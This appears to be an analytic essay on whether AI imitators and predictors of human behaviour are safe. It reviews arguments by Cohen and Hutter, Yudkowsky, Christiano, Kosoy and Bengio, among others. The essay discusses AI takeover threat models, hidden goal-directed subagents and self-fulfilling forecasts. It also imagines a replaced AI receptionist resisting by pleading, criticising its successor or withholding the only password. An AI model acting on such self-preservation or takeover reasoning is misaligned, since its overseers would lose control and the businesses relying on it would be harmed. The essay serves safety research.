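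Machine output in the data weakens the short argument for safety, which relies on what *humans* have and haven't done. If the record includes the actions of AI agents trained with reward to pursue goals, a faithful imitator will sometimes imitate those agents, and any reassurance from the human record doesn't necessarily apply to them. How much this matters depends on how the agents behaved and whether the imitator can distinguish their data from the rest.

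Cohen and Hutter's remaining objection concerns planners that are only a small edit away from an accurate model of the human. They expect an advanced learner to make the edit. They also point out that neither a loss function nor Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis higher for being close to a correct one. In the example of the cancelled appointments, a planner hypothesis would still lose its 5 bits per call even if changing one line would make it perfect.

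This is correct as a statement about Bayes' rule, but a neural network does not compare all possible hypotheses. It reaches its final state through many small adjustments, so which solutions lie close to each other could affect which one it reaches, particularly if training stops early or a mistake rarely affects the loss.

### What people would do with overwhelming power

Vasco Grilo posted extracts from Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 April 2024. Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it weak. He argued that no human has ever gained total control over humanity because none has been able to, so the lack of examples is not evidence about whether anyone would have wanted to. He added that we have no data on what people do when they suddenly acquire the power to dominate everyone else, and that some would certainly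 use it.

Barnett himself thought imitators were safe because he doubted imitation would give them godlike powers. He found this kind of safety much less interesting. There are countless ways to make an AI system safe by keeping it weak, and he didn't think relying on weakness was a sound long-term strategy.

Grilo answered that few people even try to get that sort of power. Someone who receives $10 million will not usually take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion, since investing the money safely would do more for the happiness of their family and friends. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it very fast would not be acting like a human. He also expected that there would be many imitators and that none would become overwhelmingly powerful overnight.

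Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably share people's reluctance to take large risks for more wealth. But he thought Grilo was still confusing ability with desire, because people gain power gradually when they have no way of gaining it quickly. If people could get $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, and could actually spend it, he would be surprised if fewer than 10% wanted to. Both were fairly confident that most people would not want human extinction even if they had total control. Barnett objected that this confidence comes from extrapolation, whereas the paper's argument makes it sound like an observation from thousands of years of history.

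Barnett seems to be right about the evidence, although "zero data" is a little strong. Many people have had a great deal of power, and some left office when their term ended while others started wars to get more. An imitator could learn from this that people handle power differently, but it would still have to guess what they would do with far more power than anyone has had.

His objection damages the short argument for safety much more than it helps Krueger. Suppose that 5% of people would seize control of the world if they easily could. A perfect imitator of a random person would then do so 5% of the time when it had the opportunity. It would be dangerous because it was accurate, so Cohen and Hutter could not infer safety from good imitation, at least for takeover. Takeover need not lead to extinction, though, and their point that very few people would accept extinction still has some weight.

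Even if the receptionist would secretly like to rule the world, she still forgets to ring patients back, and each forgotten call is evidence against the hypothesis that she always plans optimally. But her ordinary behaviour can't provide evidence against the hypothesis that she would start planning optimally once she had overwhelming power, because she has never had it. This is another switching hypothesis, with overwhelming power as the unprecedented event that triggers the switch, and its weight depends entirely on how many extra bits it takes to describe the switch.

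Another commenter, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, thought the argument in Cohen and Hutter's paper was extremely naive for a different reason. Some people want human extinction, or at least the deaths of a large share of humanity, and he gave violent religious extremists and some radical environmentalists as examples. An AI system that imitated them perfectly could still be an extinction risk.

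Grilo replied that such groups would not be training the most powerful models, which already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the leading models imitate a broad range of people. He added that many who call for a smaller population would not kill anyone to achieve it. He argued that terrorists' chances of causing extinction depend on their share of the world's resources, which he expected to keep shrinking.

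This addresses who trains the models more than who uses them. A model trained on the writing of a broad range of people can imitate particular kinds of people, depending on the text it is given. If that text suggests that its author is planning a massacre, an accurate imitator will continue it as such a person would. The user would then have a dangerous imitator that planned no better than the person it imitated.

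## The view that strong predictors must optimise in order to predict

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the imitator becomes a planner because it mistakenly models the demonstrator as one. Another argument, which doesn't depend on such a mistake, holds that predicting people is hard and that a system that does it well enough will have to pursue good predictions as a goal. The record of human behaviour is less reassuring here than it was against Krueger, because such a system could predict the dental receptionist perfectly, including her forgotten calls, and still have goals that she lacks.

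### Deciding what to think about

Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He was responding to proposals for an "oracle AI", a superintelligence that only answers questions, whose proponents often said it would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, make sense of its data, pick one answer from all the possible ones, and improve its own code until it is clever enough to do these things well. A computer with randomly arranged memory would almost never do any of this, so something has to steer the machine towards doing it.

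He thought people overlook this because answering a question doesn't feel like wanting anything. Someone who looks at a watch and says "7:30" is relying on a highly optimised brain, a watch they worked to buy, and a head-turning skill that began with crawling as a baby. He argued that the goal of answering questions must likewise give rise to subgoals, such as finding efficient ways to solve problems and getting the necessary information.

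An unlikely result shows that optimisation happened somewhere, but does not by itself show that the machine producing it is goal-directed. The optimisation may have happened during training, just as the search for a good bottle cap happened in its designer's head. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm for neural networks, can produce a network that knows a great deal but never planned what to learn. Yudkowsky's oracle also rewrites its own code, which a network trained to predict text does not do. Base models are closer to a "forecasting oracle", which takes past data and predicts what comes next. One reader commented in 2008 that this kind of oracle would probably arrive before one that answers questions.

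The part of the argument that applies best to them concerns attention. A predictor with limited computing time can't consider everything. To predict what the receptionist will tell a caller, it might look through the caller's past appointments or through next week's diary, but have time for only one. Cohen and Hutter build their version of Yudkowsky's argument on choices like this and call it the Attention Director Argument:

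1. Imitating a human means predicting what the human would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. For most goals, the best strategy is to gain complete control over humanity, if possible, and direct all available resources towards the goal.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

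The second step is plausible, but a fixed rule can also direct attention without comparing consequences, such as "If the caller names a dentist, look at that dentist's diary". The third step needs a part of the system that estimates how much each use of its time would improve the prediction and then picks the best one. That part would be a small planner. Training might produce one if it led to better predictions than fixed rules using the same amount of computation, but Yudkowsky gave no reason to think it usually would.

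### A subagent that models only its own computation

Cohen and Hutter are willing to suppose that the imitator contains a planner of this kind, which they call a subagent. Their main reply is about what the subagent would think its actions affect.

To choose between actions, a planner needs a model of their consequences. The subagent's actions are choices such as "examine the diary next", and it could use either of two models. Model N covers only the computation that the imitator runs to make its prediction. In this model, examining the diary changes what the network computes next, which changes the accuracy of the output. In Model M, the same choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, along with anything that computer might affect. Only a subagent that used Model M could see any point in trying to control humanity.

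A subagent with Model N may still know a great deal about Earth, since it needs this knowledge to predict people, but it has no idea that its own choices could change things there. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would have no evidence of this. Engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on the outside world until it finishes and produces an output. A running calculation may be able to affect its surroundings through unintended side channels, for example by making the hardware break its specifications. But these are unlikely to appear by accident, and a subagent that has never seen one would have no reason to look for one.

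The two models therefore fit past experience equally well, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs more than the subagent's existing model of Earth, even though Earth includes the computer the subagent runs on. A model for choosing actions must also cover the actions that the subagent doesn't take, and a description of Earth includes only the choice it makes. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the subagent has to take its model of Earth, overwrite the state of one computer in it, and run the model forward from there. The physics of the modelled world doesn't determine where to make this change, so Model M needs a further instruction to specify it.

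That instruction might not be very long. Model N needs one too, though a simpler one, because the choice of what to examine is already a variable in the computation. Suppose Model M takes 30 more bits, about enough to pick out one computer among a billion. It then has about a billionth of Model N's weight. A planner with enough at stake might act on a one-in-a-billion chance. But if the subagent expects to lose 5 bits on its current prediction, it can't gain more than 5 bits by any means, and a billionth of that is worth less than almost any improvement in how it reads the diary. Cohen and Hutter's reply is strong here partly because the subagent has so little to gain.

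They also mention in passing what may be a better reason. We can expect the subagent to exist only to the extent that it helps the imitator predict, and modelling events after the prediction would waste effort. This reason concerns what training rewards, so it applies even if the subagent doesn't weigh its models by length.

The claim that the subagent never sees its actions affect the outside world is more doubtful. It is true of a network that reads a recorded situation, outputs probabilities and stops. But an imitator might act for weeks with a memory of what it has done. Its outputs would then affect its later inputs, and a subagent inside it could find evidence for something closer to Model M. The subagent would still need a reason to sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later. Behaviour cloning doesn't provide one, because it scores each prediction separately against an action that the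 demonstrator has already taken. Rewarding the system for success over long tasks might, but that would go beyond imitation.

### A planner that only returns a plan

In January 2023 Yudkowsky made a shorter argument on Twitter, referring back to his reply about oracles. He thought the point should be clearer with imitators of humans. If a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal), he argued, then the ability to do those things is somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter call this the Rational Subroutine Argument. Their version adds a second step, in which the means-end reasoning subroutine discovers that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and then does so.

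In his remark, Yudkowsky makes only the claim about ability. This claim is plausible when a prediction requires working through the human's problem, but an imitator could predict many of the receptionist's bookings from memorised patterns. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks do plan in such cases.

The second step is much weaker. Cohen and Hutter object that people's means-end reasoning is lazier than the ideal kind. They also point out that such a subroutine must be given a goal, a set of available actions, and an account of how those actions affect the world. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that can send emails and access a bank account. The subroutine returns a sequence of keystrokes, but no computers get built unless something sends the emails and spends the money. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to think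 that anything inside the imitator would do so.

They discuss one exception. When the subroutine returns a plan, it sets certain memory locations in a computer to certain values, so if the available actions were to write values into those same locations, returning the plan would also carry it out. But the imitator uses the subroutine to predict what a human would do, and a human receptionist chooses between appointments and phone calls, not between values to write into the memory of the computer predicting her.

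This is a good answer to the idea that a planner inside an imitator would start acting for itself. It doesn't answer Krueger's argument, because an imitator doing the receptionist's job carries out whatever it predicts she would do, including any plan that comes from a wrong model of her.

### When predicting people is harder than being one

A few months later, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. GPTs are language models trained to predict the next token. He imagined a list on the internet that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The author of the list might pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Similarly, the next sentence of a scientific paper may report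 an experimental result that nobody could have predicted.

This can happen even when the writer is doing something easy. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person makes up a string of random words ending in "mongo". A mind that had read the person's social media history and gave "mongo" a probability of 20% would be extraordinarily good at inference. Its log loss on that word would be about 2.3 bits, compared with about 15.6 bits if it spread the probability evenly over 50,000 words. So the training objective keeps rewarding better inference about a person even after the predictor has become as capable as that person. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can guess and perform someone's mistakes without being equally prone to making them. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

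Critics in the comments mostly accepted that the task has no ceiling at human ability, which Yudkowsky confirmed was what he meant, but they objected to the conclusions he drew from it. One objected that *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends the modest claim that GPTs' training task is prediction, while its title makes a bolder claim about what GPTs are. Another reply describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a trained player wins a third of the time, we learn nothing interesting about that player from the difficulty of perfect play.

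A more detailed criticism was that predictors have limited computation and must use it efficiently. Often the simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors is to copy the process that produces them. Trying to predict their random errors would waste computation. This seems right, and it means that pressure for accuracy will often favour imitating human thinking.

Training will sometimes favour an inhuman method, as in the list of primes, but such a method need not involve goals in the world. A network that learned to factorise large numbers might contain a search and count as a mesa-optimiser, but it would be searching over numbers and would have no use for money or influence. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that a predictor could become better than people at some kinds of inference, but much weaker evidence that it would choose its predictions for their effects.

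### Imitating an optimiser or optimising in order to imitate

Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed the same issue a year earlier, in the comments on Christiano's post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In the post, Christiano describes Yudkowsky as relatively confident that nobody can train powerful systems by imitating human thoughts, because too much human thinking happens under the surface. Christiano found this fairly plausible but not obvious. After five years of progress in language modelling, he thought there was something like a 50-50 chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI became transformative.

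Yudkowsky replied that training on human thoughts could certainly produce powerful systems, but that in the limit it would produce a powerful mesa-optimiser that figures out how to imitate those thoughts. Christiano largely agreed about the limit. His post had already said that an AI trained on examples of someone trying to be nice would be more likely to eventually learn the physical process that produced the examples than a general habit of niceness. He disagreed about timing, and wanted to know whether a misaligned mesa-optimiser would arrive before or after superhuman behaviour.

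He distinguished two ways in which imitation and optimisation can be related. A system may optimise because it has learned to copy people, who sometimes search for good plans. Or it may use optimisation to produce the imitation. When the receptionist is arranging Thursday's appointments, the first kind of system compares a few slots, much as she would, to find one that keeps the diary tidy. The second kind searches for the best prediction of what she will do, and uses the tidiness of the diary only as a clue.

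Christiano thought it strongly appeared that the language models of 2022 optimised because they imitated humans. It was much easier to get such a model to solve a problem by having it imitate a human solving it than by setting up a situation where it had to solve the problem in order to predict human behaviour. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2023 post suggested a similar comparison between asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly and asking it to predict what a human would write while thinking step by step about the outcome. If the model does better with the human's steps, some of its ability comes from copying useful human thinking. The commenter expected each method to be better in some ways, since models also have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

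Christiano took each stronger model that still worked by imitating human optimisation as weak evidence that the change would come later than otherwise expected. He also counted the close connection between language and the difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans as weak evidence for his view. He thought it was up to Yudkowsky to provide an argument about timing, and that without one, 50% was a more reasonable place to start.

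Another commenter thought it was obvious that a mesa-optimiser must come before superhuman behaviour, because such behaviour requires optimisation. But an imitator can be superhuman just by being fast. A copy of the receptionist that answered a thousand callers at once would be superhuman at her job, even if it planned no better than she does.

Christiano's evidence is fairly good for the models he was describing, but it doesn't help much with predicting a change that might come only at far higher levels of ability, because someone who expected that change would have made the same observations in 2022. The evidence has also become harder to interpret, since an assistant's step-by-step reasoning may now come as much from reward as from imitation. According to a review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the question of what a model trained only on predicting human text could do was already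 academic by 2024, although still useful for practice.

Some commenters thought Christiano's distinction was confused. One asked whether it was just the distinction between inner alignment and inner misalignment, which is about whether a trained system has the goal its training was meant to give it. This commenter's reason was that a system that imitates an optimiser is still an optimiser. A second commenter agreed and suggested asking directly which kind of system generalises better or has simpler goals.

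They are right that the word "optimiser" doesn't separate the two cases, but neither does inner alignment. A system that searches for the most accurate prediction of the receptionist has the goal that log loss rewards, so by that standard it is aligned. It could still be dangerous if it pursued accuracy over many calls, since it might then send confusing replies to make the callers more predictable. A faithful copy of the receptionist would have no reason to do this. The two systems behave differently when human behaviour isn't what gives the lowest loss, so the suggestion to look at how they generalise is a good one, and it makes Christiano's distinction partly testable. Real systems may well fall between the two, and Christiano expected most outcomes to be messier than his two extremes.

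### Kosoy's argument from the length of a brain's description

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, responded to Christiano with an argument for expecting the change at some point. She warned that some of the ideas had only become clear to her that day. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An imitator works by something like Bayesian inference, with a simplicity prior over hypotheses that it has enough computing power to use.
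2. For its predictions to converge to exact imitation, it usually needs realisability. The networks of 2022 were too small to contain a brain, but networks are growing.
3. When they are big enough, the hypotheses will include an accurate model of the brain. Its description will be very long, so its prior probability will be very low.
4. Brains are complex but not random. A more sophisticated reasoner could infer some of their features from the rest of the world, for example from their evolutionary history.
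5. The imitator can't do this simply by having a complete model of the world with brains in it. That would take too much computation, and it would also need complicated "bridge rules" to connect the modelled world to the imitator's data.
6. The honest model of the brain will therefore lose to hypotheses that are themselves agents, and that reason better than the imitator's own learning process.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accurate model of the brain takes a billion bits, while an agent that can infer much of the brain's structure takes 100 million. The agent starts 900 million bits ahead. Each cancelled appointment counted against the optimal planner, which predicted cancellations badly. Kosoy's agent can predict them as well as the brain model does, so they don't reduce its lead. It could go on predicting correctly until a wrong prediction served its purposes.

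The last step needs the most defence because it isn't clear why a better reasoner has to be an agent. Kosoy bases this step on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where no hypothesis describes the world completely, and its extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism. She thinks these theories suggest that reasoning at this level can't be entirely separated from choosing actions for a purpose. She describes the resulting hypothesis as a "deity" that made the world as it is because this benefits it, from its own strange point of view.

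Cohen and Hutter's reply to a related argument by Christiano also applies to Kosoy's, which they don't address. In 2016 Christiano suggested that a predictor might believe that intelligent beings were broadcasting its data, and that these beings could later introduce errors to serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to sample the data from some distribution, and that a hypothesis that samples from that distribution directly is much simpler. Similarly, if Kosoy's agent has some procedure for inferring what brains are like, a hypothesis that contains only the procedure should be shorter than one that also contains the agent's goals. If the goals take just 50 bits, the hypothesis without them is 2^50 times as probable.

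Kosoy's argument depends heavily on her claim that this kind of reasoning can't be separated from purposes, because that claim is what would block the reply. Even if the claim is true, it may not be enough. A reasoner that has to choose what to think about could have accurate prediction as its only purpose. It would then be another attention director, and it could use Model N. The deity is dangerous only if it has purposes beyond the prediction, and a general connection between reasoning and purpose doesn't establish that it does.

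Another commenter tried to restate the argument without infra-Bayesianism. A model might learn that people reason in several ways, such as by deduction, by analogy or by searching their visual memory, and then search for the one that best fits the current context. This could be simpler than learning all the facts about evolution, culture and education that explain why a person reasons one way rather than another. This version is easier to believe. It is also much less alarming, because the model searches over only a few styles of human reasoning and can stop as soon as it has made its prediction. Other commenters questioned whether agents would keep their advantage under a prior that also penalises computation.

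Kosoy expected the change to come before an AI succeeded at any task requiring reasoning at least as sophisticated as inferring properties of human brains from the broader context of the world. She couldn't turn this into a concrete milestone, but she found it very believable that the language models of 2022 had not reached that point. A milestone would be hard to choose because people have written so much about brains that a base model giving a good evolutionary explanation of human memory may simply be imitating biologists. A better test would be whether the model could infer a property of the brain that nobody had yet described.

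## The view that a predictor can model agents without being one

Yudkowsky and Kosoy argued that good enough prediction requires a purpose. The opposing view is that a system can represent goals without having them. A system that predicts the dental receptionist has to represent her wish for a full diary, because that wish helps explain what she does. It doesn't follow that the system wants a full diary or anything else.

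### Simulators and characters

The pseudonymous writer janus gave the best-known early version of this view for language models in 2022. Janus compared a text predictor to the laws of physics, which govern both a person walking and a rock falling but don't have the person's goals. On this account, a base model is a simulator, and any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates.

Marks and colleagues list janus among several people who had the idea behind their persona selection model earlier. In one of their examples, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, it had to represent what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about David's goals but are wary of attributing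 goals to the model.

They use "agent" to mean, roughly, something that prefers some futures to others, works out where its actions would lead, and acts to get what it prefers. They are unsure whether a finished assistant contains any agent besides the assistant character. On the "operating system" view, the character is the only agent, and the model runs it as neutrally as a computer runs a program. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model is itself an alien agent that plays the character for its own reasons and might one day stop.

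An intermediate view is that later training adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it answers as Bob whenever the Olympics come up, it misleads its users even though neither character lies.

Marks and colleagues tested whether an assistant's preferences affect its predictions of text outside the assistant's own turns. They wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly prefers, such as a probability problem about dice, and one it strongly prefers to avoid, such as writing a script to help poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to predict what the user would write next. In this example, it gave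 the result that led to the preferred task a probability of 88% and the other result 1%. The bias persisted across 50 versions of the test, which varied the tasks and which side of the coin stood for the preferred one. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

This is some evidence that later training, rather than text prediction, produced the bias. It is weak evidence that base models have no goals, because the test looked only for the finished assistant's preferences, and a base model with a quite different goal would presumably also have given 50%. Marks and colleagues mostly assume that base models aren't agents, and set aside the more extreme views on which they are. Anthropic raises the concern that longer and more intensive later training will make finished assistants less like characters.

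A simulator with no goals could still simulate a dangerous character. Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument like this that they draw from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. In this argument, an imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. The AI in such stories takes over the world, so the imitator continues the story that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless somebody deliberately starts such a story, and that human authors don't know how to take over the world. A faithful imitation of an author would describe a takeover in general terms, and connecting the text to a computer terminal would not make the plan work.

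The reply seems right about takeover, but a character could delete a dental practice's records without a superhuman plan. The character's motive can come from fiction. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the text with the goal of making paperclips, which is common in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged that goal.

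### Human drives acquired by imitation

Ordinary people's motives may matter more than fictional ones. Bengio and colleagues think that a system trained to predict human text may learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, in ways that nobody specified or controls. Marks and colleagues similarly expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits like ambition, paranoia and resentment. They cite Tice and co-authors, who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret because it comes mainly from assistants that were also trained by reward.

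If Bengio and colleagues are right, an imitator could be harmful without being an optimal planner. Suppose an imitator does the receptionist's job and reads an email saying that the practice will replace it next month. An optimal planner would have acted long ago to prevent this. An imitator with human drives might do what some employees do, such as pleading with the owner, criticizing the new system to patients, or keeping the only copy of a password. It would be goal-directed, but no more far-sighted or thorough than a person.

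Michael Cohen is an author of both papers. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, he and Hutter told regulators that they could safely treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents, but here he and his co-authors list imitation as one of the two main sources of unwanted goals. The two positions are strictly compatible, because Cohen and Hutter defend a claim about human extinction and never deny that an imitator would have human aims. Their argument requires the imitator to act as people do, since they expect people to reject extinction.

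Human drives therefore support their case against Krueger but undercut any broader claim that imitation is safe. If an imitator clings to its job as a human would, that is evidence that training has found the human planner rather than the optimal one. But the same behaviour can do much more harm in a machine. If one receptionist in twenty would keep the password, a practice that employs one person runs a 5% risk. If 10,000 practices use the same imitator and all decide to replace it, about 500 will lose their password.

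The comparison with an employee may also understate the danger. Someone who loses a job looks for another. If the imitator represents being switched off as dying, the relevant human examples are people whose lives are in danger, and they are not lazy or cautious. Cohen had reassured Krueger that an imitator would be a weak, lazy planner like the people it copied, but that reassurance is least convincing in this kind of situation. Bengio and colleagues add that human-like drives could be dangerous when combined with superhuman abilities. As with Barnett's point about overwhelming power, there are no human examples of that combination.

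An imitator doing the receptionist's job acts on its predictions whether the underlying network has a drive or only represents one, so the distinction gives little protection in this case.

### Predicting what is true

Bengio and colleagues propose to keep prediction but change what the system predicts. Their design, the Scientist AI, has at its centre a predictor that estimates whether statements are true, where a language model estimates what someone would write next. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

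Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is a broad prior that favours causal models of the world with short descriptions, Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n observations, and y is a statement whose probability someone wants to know, given x. They call a predictor honest if it approximates this posterior. An honest predictor can be wrong, because the data may be poor or the computation too limited, but the effects of its answers play no part in determining them.

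Data preparation turns most text into records that somebody made a claim. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements go in as plain facts. During training, a second component called the Explainer has to include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations for why somebody made it, and the predictor learns to give each explanation a probability.

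Suppose the receptionist tells a difficult patient that nothing is free until Tuesday. An ordinary imitator learns to say the same thing to similar patients. The Scientist AI's dataset instead records that she said it, so the predictor can answer separately what she would tell the next such patient and whether a slot is actually free. Her wish to avoid the patient helps explain her statement, but having the same wish would not improve the predictor's answers.

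Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than imitation does, because one fact can account for what many different people say. This is plausible for the diary, where the bookings, the patients' texts and the dentists' complaints all bear on whether a slot was free. It is less obvious for subjects where nearly all the data are testimony and people share the same mistakes. Bengio and colleagues treat this expectation as an assumption to test, for example by inspecting the Explainer's proposed explanations and checking whether the predictor's answers about who claims something are consistent with its answers about whether the claim is true. They also specify what the data preparation must achieve but give no finished method for it, and they assume realisability.

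### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

Truthful data would not be enough if training rewarded predictions for their effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the rule for updating the network, and the choice between saved versions must not depend on the effects of using the predictor's answers. A developer who released two versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often would break this rule, because that version might have been better at making its forecasts come true. Observations made after release can be added to a larger dataset for a later training run, but they can't affect the current run.

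On LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues write that such a predictor *has* no stake in the outcomes of its predictions, while the paper says it is *given* no stake. The paper's wording is more accurate, because a rule about training does not by itself guarantee anything about the resulting network.

Behaviour cloning on a fixed record seems to follow the same rule, at least informally, so Krueger's imitator could come out of consequence-invariant training.

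The formal definition uses symmetries between possible futures. Let σ be a way of exchanging futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ. The exact posterior satisfies this. A half-trained network usually won't, because its errors can be lopsided, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process. Training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike.

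Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where any published forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. An agent that wanted the marker at +10 would forecast "right" whenever it was below 10 and "left" whenever it was above. Swapping left and right is a symmetry of this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the marker right at +5 must push it equally hard to the left at −5. It therefore can't steer towards +10 from both places, though it could steer towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. The protection depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how far this holds outside such examples, and the real world has few symmetries as neat as this one.

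Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem even for a predictor whose only goal is accuracy. Suppose patients hear a published forecast of the chance that the dental practice will close this year. If the forecast is low, they stay, and the chance of closure is 10%. If it is high, they leave, and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be correct, but the expected log loss is about 0.47 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second. A system that chose its forecast to minimize loss on real outcomes would announce 99% and make closure almost certain.

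The Scientist AI treats a published forecast as an intervention, so the predictor can answer "what would happen if we announced 99%?" without being rewarded for either outcome. Separate software then looks for an announcement q that remains correct once people have reacted to it:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

If there are several solutions, the software chooses by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. If there are none, it can look for the nearest approximation. Somebody still has to decide which future the system helps bring about, but that decision is in a written rule rather than in the learned weights, which seems like an improvement.

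### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To analyse this, Bengio and colleagues put the predictor behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system asks the predictor how much the release would raise the log-odds of some harmful event H, compared with withholding the answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds it. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail,

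logit Pₙ(H | guarded predictor in use) − logit Pₙ(H | every answer withheld) > A

where logit p = log [p / (1 − p)] and A is the largest increase that the designers will accept. If A is log 2 and the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 when the system withholds every answer, a predictor is dangerous if it raises the chance above about 2 in 1,000.

They argue that difficult harms require many errors in the same direction. In their example, the guardrail screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users requires it to pass 100 bad replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They note that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

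The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within any band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C × R. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it is also at most C × R. If R is 10^(−12) and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is 10^12, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability.

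So the argument depends almost entirely on the sizes of C and R, which nobody can compute directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training points towards the dangerous predictors, leaving only accidental correlations. For R they offer a geometrical argument. In an appendix they combine the two into a bound for each band B:

log (dangerous fraction) ≤ K + K₀ + log N − dΨ

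Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns of error become rare as d grows, and N is the number of such patterns. K₀ allows for a bias in the initial networks, and K allows for anything in training that favours the dangerous ones. Since d is astronomically large, they expect the last term to dominate. They acknowledge that this term could collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss and contain a large share of the predictors.

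This can happen when thousands of errors have the same cause. Suppose a predictor mistakenly believes that flattery never harms lonely people. It will approve every flattering reply to every user, and the 10,000 errors will be no rarer than the one belief that causes them. If 1% of the predictors in a band have that belief, R is at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that such a systematic misunderstanding would count as dangerous, and reply that it must then be rare and that training does not directly favour it. But a false belief can become common among predictors because it is simple or because the data are misleading, even if nothing rewards the harm.

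Krueger's proposed error has this form, since leaving out one human limit changes predictions in many situations at once. In the Scientist AI, it would often make the guardrail too cautious, because a predictor that modeled people as ruthless planners would predict more harm from them. The error could also be dangerous if the predictor modeled the people overseeing a system as planning well enough to catch every fault.

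R is also hard to estimate in practice. It describes randomly initialised networks whose loss happens to match that of a trained one, and for large networks such matches would be so rare that nobody could find examples by sampling at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics and searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none would not establish it.

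Even a small bound would not cover deliberate misuse, scattered honest mistakes, attacks on the system, several predictors interacting, or agents that use the predictor as a part. The definition of danger also uses Pₙ's estimate of the probability of harm, so if the dataset contains no sign of some hazard, a predictor that brings it about may not count as dangerous. The argument must also assume that the posterior is safe behind its own guardrail, because many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a serious risk. A simpler result holds even if C is large. With enough computation the predictor approaches Pₙ, so it is eventually safe if the guarded posterior is safe, but this gives no assurance about any predictor trained with limited computation.

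### Hidden agents and useful ones

Kosoy's argument is a problem for the target itself, because the most probable explanation of the data might be an agent with its own goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent. If such an explanation became dominant, it would appear in the predictor's stated reasons, and an honest estimate of the harm the agent would do should make the guardrail withhold more answers.

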